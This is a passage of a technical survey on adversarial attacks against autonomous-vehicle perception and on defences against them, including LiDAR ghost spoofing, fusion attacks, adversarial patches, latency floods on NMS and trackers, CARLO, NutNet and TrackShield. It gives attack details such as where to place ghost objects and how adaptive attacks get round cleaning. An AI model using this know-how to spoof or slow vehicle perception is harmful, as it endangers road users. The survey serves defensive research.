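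A stop sign is visible from far away, but a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van. A car at 50 km/h that brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 12 metres to stop. If the detector first reports the pedestrian at 15 metres, the car has 3 metres to spare, and a six-frame wait uses 2.8 of them. An attacker who wants to force an emergency stop would place the ghost at this distance, where waiting to confirm an object is most dangerous.

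The system can reduce the risk from waiting by making the wait depend on distance, or by braking gently at once and hard only after the check has passed. With gentle braking, a ghost would cause a short slowdown, and the vehicle would start slowing for a real pedestrian before the check finished. For objects very close to the vehicle, though, a check has to work within a single frame.

### Shadows in a laser scan

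LiDAR makes such a check possible. The sensor sends out laser pulses in many directions and records a point wherever one is reflected, producing a three-dimensional point cloud in which a detector finds objects. But an attacker at the roadside or in another car can receive the pulses and send false ones back. The delay of each false pulse sets the distance at which its point appears.

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) could reliably place at most 200 false points with their equipment, within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead produces about 2,000 points, but 60 false points were enough to create a ghost car at that distance in more than 80 percent of attempts on each of three detectors.

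They argue that detectors learn to recognise cars from very few points, because distant cars and those partly hidden behind others produce only a few. The detectors do not account for why there are so few. Sun and colleagues moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars to open road just ahead of the vehicle, and all three detectors still reported every car with almost unchanged confidence. Training on false points lowered the attack's success rate only from 83.6 to 70.1 percent on one detector and from 88.3 to 79.7 percent on another, and accuracy on the hardest real cars fell by more than 10 percent.

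Their defence, CARLO, tests for the missing reason. Light travels in a straight line, so each point in the cloud shows that the path from the sensor to that point is empty. CARLO divides the reported bounding box into cells 25 cm wide and calculates the share that the laser passed through:

f = free cells / all cells in the box

The value of f is low for a real car, which stops the laser at its surface, and high for a ghost made of a few scattered points, which leaves most of the box empty. This test takes about 100 ms per vehicle, which is too slow to run on every object. CARLO therefore starts with a 5 ms test that calculates what share of the points in the direction of the box lies behind it. Only doubtful cases get the slow test, so the average is 8.5 ms per vehicle.

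Smaller ghosts are harder to expose by counting points. In the KITTI driving data, a real pedestrian has 206 points on average, about as many as an attacker can inject. Shadow-Catcher, by Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), therefore examines the ground behind the object. A solid object casts a shadow in the point cloud, an area with no points because no pulse can reach it. They examined 607 objects in KITTI by hand and found shadows behind 98 percent of them. The length of the shadow follows from similar triangles:

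l = d × h / (H − h)

Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is its height and H is the height of the sensor.

If a sensor is 2 metres above the road and a reported car is 1.5 metres tall, with its far side 8 metres away, the car's shadow should be 8 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 24 metres long and cover the road from 8 to 32 metres. Hau and colleagues measured how many points the laser returns from empty ground at each distance. By their figures, a strip of road 2 metres wide between 10 and 30 metres returns about 1,650 points, and a real car would remove nearly all of them. A false point removes at most one, because it replaces the true return of a single pulse. An attacker who adds 200 false points therefore leaves at least 1,450 points from road that the car should have hidden.

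Real scans contain stray points, so Shadow-Catcher allows for some points inside a shadow. It scores the points in the expected shadow area, with weights that reduce the influence of measurement errors, and recognises false shadows of cars, pedestrians and cyclists with more than 94 percent accuracy. It takes 3 to 21 ms per object.

The check only works at close range. The laser's points on the ground thin out with distance, so beyond about 10 metres an attacker with 200 points could also imitate the shadow. Hau and colleagues consider 10 metres sufficient, because the known attacks place ghosts right in front of the vehicle. This distance is enough for a vehicle waiting at a traffic light, but a car at 50 km/h has to start braking for anything 12 metres ahead, so a ghost just outside the check's range can still cause an emergency stop. A LiDAR with more lasers would extend that range, unless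 attackers learn to inject more points.

### Attacks on the laser checks

CARLO lowered the average success rate of ghost cars to 5.5 percent in its developers' tests. At least 99.5 percent of the objects it flagged were ghosts, and the few real cars it flagged were all at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, designed to make the detector draw a smaller box with less empty space. The attack failed, but it could only shift and rotate the whole set of false points, which hardly changes the size of the box. An attacker who rearranged individual points might do better.

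Hau and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about Shadow-Catcher and adds false points to the shadow of a real pedestrian, so that the system discards the pedestrian as a ghost. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second classifier, which separates the shadow of a ghost from a real shadow that someone has filled with points. This classifier was right about 96 percent of the time, and they report that the system withstood an attacker with full knowledge of it. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) detect the reverse attack, which hides real objects, by searching for shadows that have no reported object in front of them.

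Xiao and colleagues object that hand-written rules like these are too simple, since a real car close to the vehicle also has few points if another car partly hides it. They instead propose a local objectness predictor designed to counter appearing attacks. It divides the scene into narrow vertical columns and uses a network trained to predict, from the points in a column and their distance, whether the column belongs to a real object. The training needs no examples of attacks, because the boxes around real objects show which columns belong to one. When the detector reports a car, the system deletes it if the network classifies most of the columns inside its box as false.

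The tests covered three attacks and three detectors, and in most of them the predictor removed at least 70 percent of the ghost cars. The best earlier defence removed less than 30 percent with a similar loss of accuracy, far below what CARLO's own results suggest. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier defences to their design, because most target one specific attack. They call their study of adaptive attacks preliminary.

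*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a check that uses earlier laser scans to predict where objects should be and compares the prediction with the detector's output. It detected false cars with a 98 percent success rate and ran 41 times a second. A ghost that appears suddenly doesn't match the prediction, but neither does a real car coming out of a side road, and a ghost that approaches gradually might match it.

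### When camera and LiDAR disagree

These laser checks all deal with ghosts in the LiDAR data. If the attacker deceives the camera instead, comparing the two sensors' data can expose the ghost. The system calculates where each object in the point cloud should appear in the image and looks for a matching detection. A perturbation of the camera image adds no points to the laser scan, so if the camera detects a ghost pedestrian on an empty road, the scan shows no object there. The comparison can also expose ghosts in the LiDAR data, because false laser points do not add a car to the image.

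The cross-check is weaker for distant and small objects. Hau and colleagues found that a real pedestrian between 45 and 50 metres away has only 16 laser points on average, so a lack of points at that range is weak evidence that an object is fake. The cross-check also misses some pictures, such as a stop sign on a billboard or on the back of a truck, because the laser detects the solid surface behind the picture and only the camera can read the sign.

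A system also needs a rule for what to do when its two sensors disagree. If it accepts only objects that both report, an attacker must deceive both to create a ghost, but can hide a real pedestrian by deceiving either one. Accepting any object that either sensor reports makes it harder to hide real objects but easier to create ghosts. A third sensor, such as radar, would allow a majority vote, but Hau and colleagues point out that this assumes most of the sensors are not under attack.

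Researchers also disagree about whether to delete a suspicious object. Xiao and colleagues defend deletion because a tracker keeps a real object for 60 frames, even if the check wrongly removes it from some of them. This protects only objects that already have a track. A pedestrian who has just come into view has none, and a single wrong deletion may restart the count of six frames. Man and colleagues recommend leaving the object in the list and using the check only to warn the software that plans the vehicle's path. The vehicle can then slow down without stopping, although that may be enough for an attacker who wants to delay it.

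An attacker can also exploit the way a system matches camera and LiDAR data. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so a box in the image corresponds to a long, widening region of space called a frustum. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack that places a few tens of false laser points inside the frustum of a real car, but at a different distance. The laser scan then appears to contain a car in the same direction as the one in the image, so the data from the two sensors seem consistent. The attack succeeded against all five camera-LiDAR models tested, without requiring knowledge of how they work.

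Two further comparisons might expose such a ghost. A car at 10 metres should look four times as wide in the image as the same car at 40 metres, so a size comparison would flag a ghost at 10 metres that has been matched to the image of a car at 40. The real car's laser points would also lie behind the ghost, which CARLO's quick test checks for. A ghost only a few metres from the real car would be harder to detect by size, but it could still make the vehicle brake if the system registers the car ahead as suddenly closer.

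The most demanding attack deceives both sensors independently. In the PercepGuard tests, an attacker who controlled the camera, the LiDAR and the speed sensor at once still failed 73 percent of the time, but the attacks were simulated and aimed to make the detector mislabel objects. Man and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yulong Cao and colleagues in which a physical object evaded both camera and LiDAR. A ghost is much harder to build, because it needs a false image and false laser points that match in place, size and movement as the vehicle drives. However, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, still lists the fragility of combined sensors among the problems that researchers have overlooked.

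## Cleaning the image before detection

Cleaning tries to remove the attacker's perturbation from the image before the detector runs. If it succeeds, the ghosts never form and add no work for NMS or the tracker. A cleaning step can also run in front of any detector without retraining it. A consistency check, by contrast, examines ghosts after the detector has reported them. In a flood of ghosts, that is too late to prevent the delay, because NMS has already processed thousands of boxes.

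Some methods transform the whole image, while others look for a suspicious region and cover it. Cleaning has to process every image, although nearly all images in normal use have not been attacked. It adds time to each frame and can destroy real detail even in these images.

### Transforming the whole image

The simplest transformations discard fine detail, where small perturbations tend to be. JPEG compression divides the image into small squares, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, which removes many weak ones. Bit-depth reduction rounds the colour values themselves. With 5 bits per colour, each colour has 32 possible values instead of 256, spaced about 8/255 apart. Rounding usually removes a change of 1/255, but a change of 8/255 nearly always moves the colour to the next value and survives. Coarser rounding would remove larger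 changes, along with more of the picture.

Diffusion-based purification adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. This is slow because the network usually has to run many times per image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patches. DIFFender, the one that uses a diffusion model, took about 12 seconds per image, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second records more than 360 frames. The EVADE evaluation tested both compression and purification against floods.

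Random resizing takes much less computation. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) multiply the height of the image by a random factor and leave the width unchanged. A flood pattern depends on the exact arrangement of its pixels, so squashing or stretching the image disrupts it, but a slightly squashed car is still recognisable. The factor is random so that the attacker cannot simply compute a new pattern for the new height.

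They tested this defence against Phantom Sponges and their own variant of that attack, which directly reduces the overlap between ghost boxes instead of shrinking the boxes. The table shows the variant's results on YOLOv5l, a large YOLOv5 model, with driving images and a total budget of 70.

| Image | Height multiplied by | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time (ms) | Total time (ms) | Original objects still detected |
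|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 1 | 125 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 100% |
| attacked | 1 | 14,061 | 11.2 | 28.4 | 41.5% |
| attacked | 0.65–0.80 | 569 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 75.8% |
| attacked | 0.80–0.95 | 3,882 | 1.8 | 18.8 | 70.2% |
| attacked | 1.05–1.20 | 8,393 | 3.3 | 20.5 | 49.8% |
| attacked | 1.20–1.35 | 7,147 | 3.1 | 19.9 | 47.0% |

Shrinking the height by 20 to 35 percent cut NMS time by 90.18 percent and total time by 37 percent, which brought both back to their levels on clean images. Resizing must have made the pattern itself much less effective, because the number of candidates fell by 96 percent before NMS deleted anything, while the number of grid cells fell by only 20 to 35 percent. Schoof and colleagues suggest that boxes overlap more in a smaller image, so NMS deletes them sooner, but that would not explain the drop before NMS.

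Even with the best setting, the detector missed almost a quarter of the objects it had found in the clean image. Resizing itself causes part of this loss. Schoof and colleagues do not report results for resized clean images, but the effect can be roughly estimated from three of their attacks that failed to create a flood of ghost objects. In those cases, the detector still found about 98 percent of the objects without resizing, 84 to 92 percent with shrinking, and only 65 to 85 percent with enlarging. A vehicle that resized every frame would therefore miss more objects even when nobody was attacking it.

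The 569 remaining candidates are also more than four times the normal number. They add no measurable delay, but they could include a ghost that makes the vehicle brake. (Some of the published figures for the medium-sized model duplicate those for the small and large models, apparently by mistake. This does not affect the settings in the table.)

### Finding and masking a patch

Transforming the whole image works less well against a patch, because the attacker can use any colours in it to make the pattern strong enough to survive. Patch defences try to find the patch and cover it. SAC finds it with a network trained on images with known patches. Jedi covers areas whose pixel values are unusually unpredictable, and LGS smooths areas where the colours change sharply. All three depend on an assumption about what patches look like.

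NutNet, which Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) present in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, learns what ordinary images look like and covers any part of an image that does not fit. It divides a 416 by 416 pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels, each about as tall as the smallest patch that Lin and colleagues found effective in earlier attacks. An autoencoder with only about 5,000 parameters then reconstructs each block. It should reconstruct sky, road or clothing well and a patch badly.

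An autoencoder trained only on clean images may learn to copy any input, including adversarial patches. To prevent this in NutNet, Lin and colleagues also paste blocks of random noise onto the training images and train the network to output meaningless noise for those blocks. The training therefore needs no examples of real patches.

NutNet combines two masks to decide which pixels to cover:

m = m₁ × m₂

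NutNet paints a pixel grey only if two masks, m₁ and m₂, are both 1 at that pixel. The mask m₁ is 1 for every pixel in a block whose average reconstruction error exceeds a threshold κ₁, and m₂ is 1 for every pixel whose own error exceeds a second threshold κ₂. With m₁ alone, NutNet would cover a whole block when only a corner contained part of a patch, and with m₂ alone, it would scatter grey dots over real objects. On clean pictures of people, YOLOv3 had an average precision of 95.1 with the combined mask, 91.2 with m₁ alone and 89.5 with m₂ alone.

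Many patch defences deal only with attacks that hide objects, but Lin and colleagues also tested appearing attacks. They made two patches, which YOLOv2 reports as a stop sign and a person, and placed them in 1,000 driving images. In this test, average precision measures how reliably a detector reports the patch as the chosen object, so a good defence should bring it close to zero. The averages below cover 11 combinations of patch and detector.

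| Defence | Average precision for the ghost object |
|---|---|
| None | 80.1 |
| ObjectSeeker | 82.0 |
| SAC | 80.5 |
| Jedi | 69.5 |
| LGS | 63.7 |
| NutNet | 2.1 |

ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many masked copies of the image and combines the results. This can recover an object that a patch has hidden, but it does not remove a false object.

Printed patches gave similar results. In videos longer than 40 seconds, NutNet cut the share of frames in which YOLOv2 detected the ghost stop sign from 96.3 percent to zero, and for the ghost person from 98.7 to 5.6 percent. In a 40-second video at 30 frames a second, 5.6 percent is about 67 frames, and a typical tracker would still start a track if six of them were consecutive.

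### Accuracy and speed with NutNet

Lin and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.4 percent on clean images. The loss was somewhat larger on COCO, where the three YOLO detectors lost 0.3 to 1.9 points of mAP50.

The loss on clean images also depends on NutNet's thresholds. The strictest setting removed the ghost person completely, but YOLOv2's average precision on clean images fell from 84.7 to 80.0. With the most lenient setting, average precision was 87.7 on clean images but 45.7 for the ghost. A setting in between gave 86.8 on clean images and 1.4 for the ghost. Thresholds tuned only against hiding patches would probably be too lenient against ghosts, because protection against hiding patches mostly improved as the thresholds rose.

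The main results of the independent comparison by Zheng and colleagues concern patches that hide people. NutNet had the best average of the nine defences tested on all 11 detectors, raising average precision from 30.7 to 76.5. However, on YOLOv7, the detector that the patches harmed least, NutNet slightly lowered average precision, from 65.1 to 63.7.

Lin and colleagues report that NutNet makes detection only about 8 percent slower, but Zheng and colleagues measured 71 ms per image for NutNet, which may include the detector's own running time. At 30 frames a second, only 33 ms are available for each image. A developer would have to time NutNet on the vehicle's own hardware.

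*PAD* (Jing and colleagues, 2024) proposes another way to find patches, which needs no training and works with any detector. The method came close to NutNet's average in the independent comparison, but it took about 30 seconds per image and, in tests with printed patches, tended to mistake people for patches. The more recent *AntiStyler* masks pixels that have the random-looking style typical of patches, and its developers describe it as fast.

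### What cleaning leaves in the image

None of these methods is likely to remove an ordinary picture of a person projected onto the road. The picture shows things like skin and cloth, which NutNet's autoencoder has learned to reconstruct. Compression and resizing leave a projected pedestrian about as recognisable as a real one. Purification may sharpen the picture, since a diffusion model tends to make images look more natural. Detecting such a ghost requires other evidence, such as the reflected light and surface texture that GhostBusters uses.

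Patch removal also seems unsuited to the usual flooding attacks, because their perturbations cover most or all of the image. NutNet's autoencoder might reconstruct the altered blocks, which would leave the ghosts in place. If it failed to reconstruct them, NutNet would paint much of the image grey and hide the real objects too. Lin and colleagues did not test this case. *PBCAT* (2025) points out a similar gap for physical attacks, where most defences target patches rather than patterns that cover most of an object's surface.

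### Attackers who plan for the cleaning

An attacker who knows about NutNet can add its reconstruction error to the loss, to optimise for a patch that both deceives the detector and is easy to reconstruct. Lin and colleagues tried this with patches that hide people. When they gave the reconstruction error a large weight, the patch mostly got past NutNet but no longer worked well. Average precision on undefended YOLOv2 was 78.0, compared with 31.0 for the original patch. With a small weight, the patch was more effective (52.0), but NutNet removed it and average precision rose to 78.6. Throughout the optimisation, changes that helped one aim harmed the other.

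This result may not hold for ghost objects. A patch that hides a person has to look unusual, but a patch that creates a false stop sign can be made to look more and more like a real one, up to a printed photograph of a stop sign. A closer resemblance would probably make the patch easier to reconstruct and also raise the detector's score.

The test also left out part of the defence. Lin and colleagues note that an attacker cannot use the gradient of the complete defence, because each pixel is either masked or not, and a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change which pixels are masked. Rounding in JPEG compression causes the same problem. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around it by running the real defence on the image but calculating the gradient with a smooth substitute. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with random defences by averaging the attack's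 loss over many random transformations, so that the pattern works for most of them.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) used both techniques against cleaning in an edge-cloud system, where a small image classifier on a device sends an image to a larger model in the cloud whenever its confidence is low. The attack lowers the classifier's confidence to overload the cloud. It raised the share of images sent there from 46.3 to 99.9 percent.

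They then tried twelve settings of six transformations that need no training: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, added noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and bit-depth reduction combined with the median filter. When the attacker did not account for the cleaning, strong JPEG compression worked best, but it lowered the share only to 85.6 percent. When the attacker did account for it, the share was at least 99.8 percent in all twelve settings. Cleaning also lowered the small model's accuracy on unattacked images by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the proportion of them it sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

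GateDrain tested a system without an object detector, so it did not measure ghost counts or NMS slowdown. A budget of 0.5/255 was enough to send nearly every image to the cloud, and the cleaning tests allowed sixteen times as much, 8/255. Floods need larger changes, since even about 4.6/255 per value was too weak in the tests of Underload, so someone attacking a detector has less room to compensate for cleaning.

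The closest evidence on ghosts comes from the brightness test in Groundswell. Optimising the pattern over varied brightness, a form of EOT, restored some of the candidates that darkening had removed. An attacker who optimised over random heights might also recover some of the candidates that resizing removes. Schoof and colleagues did not test this, so their 90 percent reduction applies only to an attacker who does not expect the resizing.

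## Limiting how many detections the system processes

A developer can keep ghosts from overloading the software by capping the number of boxes each step accepts, without having to identify which boxes are ghosts. If NMS never takes in more than 2,000 boxes, an attacker who creates 19,000 can delay it no more than one who creates 2,000. Because a cap depends only on the number of boxes, it works whether the ghosts come from a sticker on the lens, a projected pattern or flipped bits in the detector's memory. Disguising the ghosts can defeat robust training, consistency checks and cleaning, but it does not get more of them past a cap.

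However, a cap does not stop a single believable ghost, and it discards real objects when a scene contains more of them than the cap allows. Its effect also depends on where in the process the developer applies it.

### Caps before and after NMS

In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues distinguish between admission caps and emission caps. An admission cap limits how many items enter a costly step, which bounds that step's work. An emission cap limits how many results leave a step, which bounds the work of later steps but not necessarily that of the step itself.

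The Ultralytics software for YOLO detectors limits both how many boxes enter NMS and how many results are kept afterwards. It drops the low-confidence boxes, sorts the rest and passes at most 30,000 of them to NMS (max_nms). After NMS, it keeps at most 300 results (max_det). At the usual image size, max_nms never takes effect, because even YOLOv5 outputs only 25,200 boxes. The max_det limit doesn't reduce the work NMS does, because it applies only after NMS has finished. If 19,000 candidates enter and none overlap, NMS makes about 180 million comparisons and keeps all 19,000 boxes before the software discards all but 300.

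Lowering max_det to 10 would not reduce those 180 million comparisons, while lowering max_nms to 2,000 would cut them to about 2 million. The EVADE evaluation lowered max_det and counted the boxes left after NMS, so its result concerns the load on the tracker, not the speed of NMS.

An emission cap could reduce computation if NMS stopped once it had kept enough boxes. NMS compares each box it keeps with the remaining candidates, so finding K boxes among n candidates takes at most K × n comparisons. For 300 boxes and 19,000 candidates, that is 5.7 million comparisons, about a thirtieth of the number needed to compare every pair. But the routine Ultralytics uses finds every surviving box before the software shortens the list.

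Under attack, an admission cap preserves more real objects when the ghosts rank lower. The max_nms cap keeps the boxes with the highest confidence. Phantom Sponges creates low-scoring ghosts, so a lower cap would discard mostly ghosts and keep the real objects. Daedalus creates high-scoring ghosts, which could fill the whole quota. NMS would finish on time under either attack, but under Daedalus it might have no real objects left to process. Gu and colleagues found no published measurement of how NMS time under attack changes with this cap, although testing it only requires changing one number in existing software.

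A system can also limit the time spent on NMS. The Ultralytics software abandons the remaining images in a batch if NMS takes too long. This bounds the delay on any hardware, but the attacker then causes missing detections instead of late ones.

Dudi Biton and colleagues suggested constant-time NMS in 2023 to hide information from attackers, not to prevent delays. The running time of NMS reveals something about how many boxes the detector found, and an attacker who cannot see inside the detector can use this to improve an attack. The simplest way to hide the running time is to make NMS take as long on every image as it does in the worst case. With the Groundswell timings for YOLOv5s, NMS would then take about 31 ms on every frame instead of 1.7 ms, so the defence would permanently cause the delay that the attacker wanted. A developer would first have to lower the worst case with an admission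 cap.

### Detectors without NMS

Newer detectors avoid the problem by not using NMS. A conventional YOLO detector needs NMS because it is trained to predict several boxes for the same object. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 instead use one-to-one assignment, which matches each labelled object to one of the network's 8,400 predictions during training, so the network learns to give a high score to only one box per object. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), YOLO26's training procedure first narrows the choice to seven candidates and then picks one. The trained detector outputs at most 300 objects without comparing any boxes.

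YOLO26 has a second output branch that proposes several boxes per object and still needs NMS. Developers can choose it for higher accuracy, but this brings back the step that floods exploit. Security is not the main reason for removing NMS. An analysis of the detector, *YOLO26* (2026), cites its developers' claim that it runs about 43 percent faster on ordinary processors than versions with NMS.

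RT-DETR is a transformer with 300 slots, each of which outputs one box and its class scores. During training, an algorithm pairs slots with labelled objects one to one. This pairing takes a lot of computation, but an attacker cannot exploit it because, as Gu and colleagues point out, there are no labelled objects to pair with when the detector is in use.

Without NMS, ghosts no longer add to the detector's own computation. But each of the three detectors can still report up to 300 objects, and the tracker has to process them.

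### A flood that reaches the tracker

*TrackFlood*, published in September 2026, measures what happens then. The attack tries to make the detector report as many objects as possible. PGD cannot work with a plain count, which jumps from one whole number to the next, so the attack replaces it with a sum of smooth terms, one for each prediction:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(c − 0.25)))

Here c is the prediction's confidence and 0.25 is the detection threshold. The term is almost 0 at a confidence of 0.05, 0.38 at 0.24, 0.62 at 0.26 and almost 1 at 0.90. The attack also rewards ghosts for being far apart, because ghosts close together may end up as one track instead of each starting their own. This objective worked poorly against RT-DETR, so for that detector the attack pushes the confidence of every slot towards 0.55.

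The tests used universal patterns on KITTI driving images and ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, with the detector on the graphics processor and the tracker on the main processor. At every budget, the detectors took 0.99 to 1.01 times as long as on clean images, but the trackers slowed down. The table gives the total time for detector and tracker as a multiple of the time on clean images. A frame misses its deadline if it takes more than 33 ms.

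| Detector | Tracker | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Deadlines missed at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 2.59 | 6.90 | 62% |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 4.37 | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 3.08 | 3.10 | 0% |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 1.51 | 2.19 | 78% |

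At 8/255, the attack caused a measurable slowdown, but none of these combinations missed a deadline on this hardware. Severe delays required a budget four times as large, 32/255. The slowdown grows with the number of reported objects. At 32/255, YOLOv10 reported 238 objects per frame, compared with about 6 on clean images. YOLO26 levelled off at 98, which explains why its slowdown hardly changed between 16/255 and 32/255.

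Whether a system misses deadlines also depends on how much spare time it has. BoT-SORT, another tracker in the tests, takes an extra 12 to 21 ms per frame to compensate for the camera's movement. Together with RT-DETR, it missed the deadline in 70 percent of frames at a budget of 4/255, where the attack added only about 1 percent to the total time, and in 85 percent at 8/255. A weak flood can therefore matter in a system that is already close to its limit.

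These figures are harder to apply to a vehicle for two reasons. First, many of the ghosts were chairs, umbrellas and other objects irrelevant to driving, and software that filters out such classes before tracking would remove those ghosts. Second, the total times assume that the detector waits for the tracker before starting on the next frame. If the two run in parallel, the tracker slows the system only when it takes longer than the detector.

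TrackFlood includes a defence that places an admission cap between the detector and the tracker. The cap keeps only the detections with the highest confidence, up to a fixed number per frame or per region of the image. The total times in the next table are for the 8/255 attack with ByteTrack.

| Detector | Cap | Clean detections admitted | Total time, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | none | 100% | 1.08 |
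| RT-DETR | 40 per frame | 97% | 1.07 |
| RT-DETR | 20 per frame | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 per frame | 42% | 1.01 |
| RT-DETR | 3 per region | 33% | 1.04 |
| YOLO26 | none | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 10 per frame | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 per frame | 67% | 1.03 |
| YOLO26 | 3 per region | 88% | 1.09 |

On RT-DETR, the cap of 10 restores nearly normal speed but keeps only 42 percent of the detections on clean images. That loss is too large to justify removing an 8 percent delay that caused no missed deadlines. The cap might be worthwhile against the 32/255 attack, but *TrackFlood* gives no results for that case. The regional cap, which is meant to counter scattered ghosts, was slower on RT-DETR than the cap of 10 and discarded more of the clean-image detections.

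The 42 percent figure may overstate the loss of real objects. RT-DETR produced about 23 detections per frame, compared with about 6 for the YOLO detectors on the same images, so some of the discarded detections may have been false or irrelevant. However, an attacker who knows about the cap could give the ghosts higher confidence than the real objects, and the cap would then discard the real ones first.

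### Why ghosts pile up over time

A cap on each frame leaves another gap, because the tracker remembers objects from earlier frames. The objects it remembers, including those it has recently lost, form the track pool. Suppose the detector reports at most 300 objects per frame and the tracker keeps a lost object for 30 frames. If each frame brings 300 new ghosts, the pool can grow to about

300 × 30 = 9,000 tracks

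A tracker with 9,000 tracks and 300 new detections has to compare 2.7 million pairs, even if no single frame has exceeded its cap on detections. With 20 tracks and 20 detections, it would compare 400.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack designed to exploit this weakness. The attack divides the image into regions, for example top, middle and bottom. Ghosts first fill the top region for as many frames as the tracker needs to confirm them. They then vanish and new ghosts fill the middle region, while the tracker keeps the lost top ghosts in memory in case they return. The attack makes the top ghosts reappear in the same places shortly before the tracker would delete them, so the tracker keeps them for another full period.

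The attacker needs white-box access to the detector but does not need to know the tracker's exact settings. As in Phantom Sponges, the loss has terms that raise the ghosts' confidence and shrink their boxes. Another term makes returning ghosts match their old tracks.

On pedestrian videos, with YOLOv5, the simple tracker SORT and an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Phantom Sponges raised the processing time to 199 ms per frame, Overload to 411 ms and SlowTrack to 1,082 ms. Ma and colleagues also varied the detector's confidence threshold, the maximum number of boxes and the overlap limits. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced the increase in tracks only from about 92-fold to 68-fold. Ma and colleagues concluded that better settings cannot fully stop the attack.

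SlowTrack was tested only digitally, but *SlowPerception* (2024) reports a similar attack with a projector. On average, that attack filled the pool with 1,918 tracks and caused a delay of 2.5 seconds.

### Limits inside the tracker

A defence against this attack has to limit what the tracker stores and compares. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs inside ByteTrack and needs no retraining. ByteTrack matches detections to tracks in three stages. It first matches the confident detections, then matches less confident ones to active tracks that are still unmatched, and finally handles tracks that it has not yet confirmed. The less confident detections are useful because they are often real objects that are partly hidden. An attacker can flood any of the three stages, so each needs its own limit.

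TrackShield monitors six quantities in every frame:

- the number of tracks in the pool
- the change in that number since the previous frame
- the number of detections that match no track
- the number of tracks multiplied by the number of detections
- the share of tracks that find a match
- the share of detections that find a match

The last two help distinguish a flood of ghost objects from a busy street, where real objects keep matching from frame to frame. In the tests, a median of 55 percent of detections matched on clean video and 25 percent under attack. TrackShield uses counts instead of running times because running times differ between devices and rise when a processor overheats.

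TrackShield compares each quantity with its recent average and divides the difference by the usual variation. If the pool normally holds 20 tracks and varies by about 3, a pool of 35 gets a score of (35 − 20) / 3 = 5. It adds up the scores that point towards an attack and treats the frame as abnormal if the total exceeds 6.

In an abnormal frame, the tracker starts at most 15 new tracks, giving priority to the detections with the highest confidence. If at least three of the last five frames were abnormal, TrackShield also deletes likely ghosts from the pool. A track counts as a likely ghost if it meets at least two of three conditions: it is less than three frames old, it has matched fewer than two detections, or its confidence is below 0.3. Every new track meets the first two conditions in its first frame, so while this pruning is active, TrackShield deletes every new track immediately,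 including that of a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

A hard guard works independently of the monitor and is always on. It caps the number of tracks and detections that enter each matching stage. In the main test the caps were 24 tracks and 20 detections in the first stage, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore never compares more than

24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs

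in one frame, even if an attacker fools the monitor completely. Gu and colleagues measured the effect against SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, with a detector that reported up to 500 objects per frame. They set the deadline at 50 ms because the system took more than 33 ms even without an attack.

| Input | Defence | Average number of tracks | Tracking time (ms) | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
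| clean | none | 20.5 | 3.27 | 0% |
| clean | all parts | 20.5 | 4.35 | 0% |
| attacked | none | 1,677.7 | 139.90 | 100% |
| attacked | birth limit and pruning | 365.0 | 44.18 | 100% |
| attacked | hard guard | 489.7 | 12.62 | 79.6% |
| attacked | all parts | 1.8 | 6.27 | 0.7% |

The hard guard provides most of the speedup, cutting tracking time by 91 percent without deciding which objects are ghosts. On its own, however, it doesn't stop the pool from growing, because it leaves excess tracks out of the comparison but keeps them in memory, and many never expire in this version of ByteTrack. The tracker still has to predict each track's position and sort them all, which takes longer as the attack continues unless pruning is added.

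### What the tracker still finds

The 6.27 ms result is less reassuring once one looks at the tracker's output. The usual accuracy score is MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), which counts three kinds of error over all frames:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / real objects

An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one object with another. Gu and colleagues calculated MOTA on 400 frames with 12,075 labelled boxes, in a run separate from the timing measurements.

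| Input | Defence | Missed | False | Identity switches | MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | none | 3,860 | 1,175 | 89 | 57.57 |
| clean | TrackShield | 4,007 | 1,162 | 83 | 56.51 |
| attacked | none | 8,263 | 189,508 | 752 | −1,544.08 |
| attacked | TrackShield | 12,047 | 36 | 0 | −0.07 |

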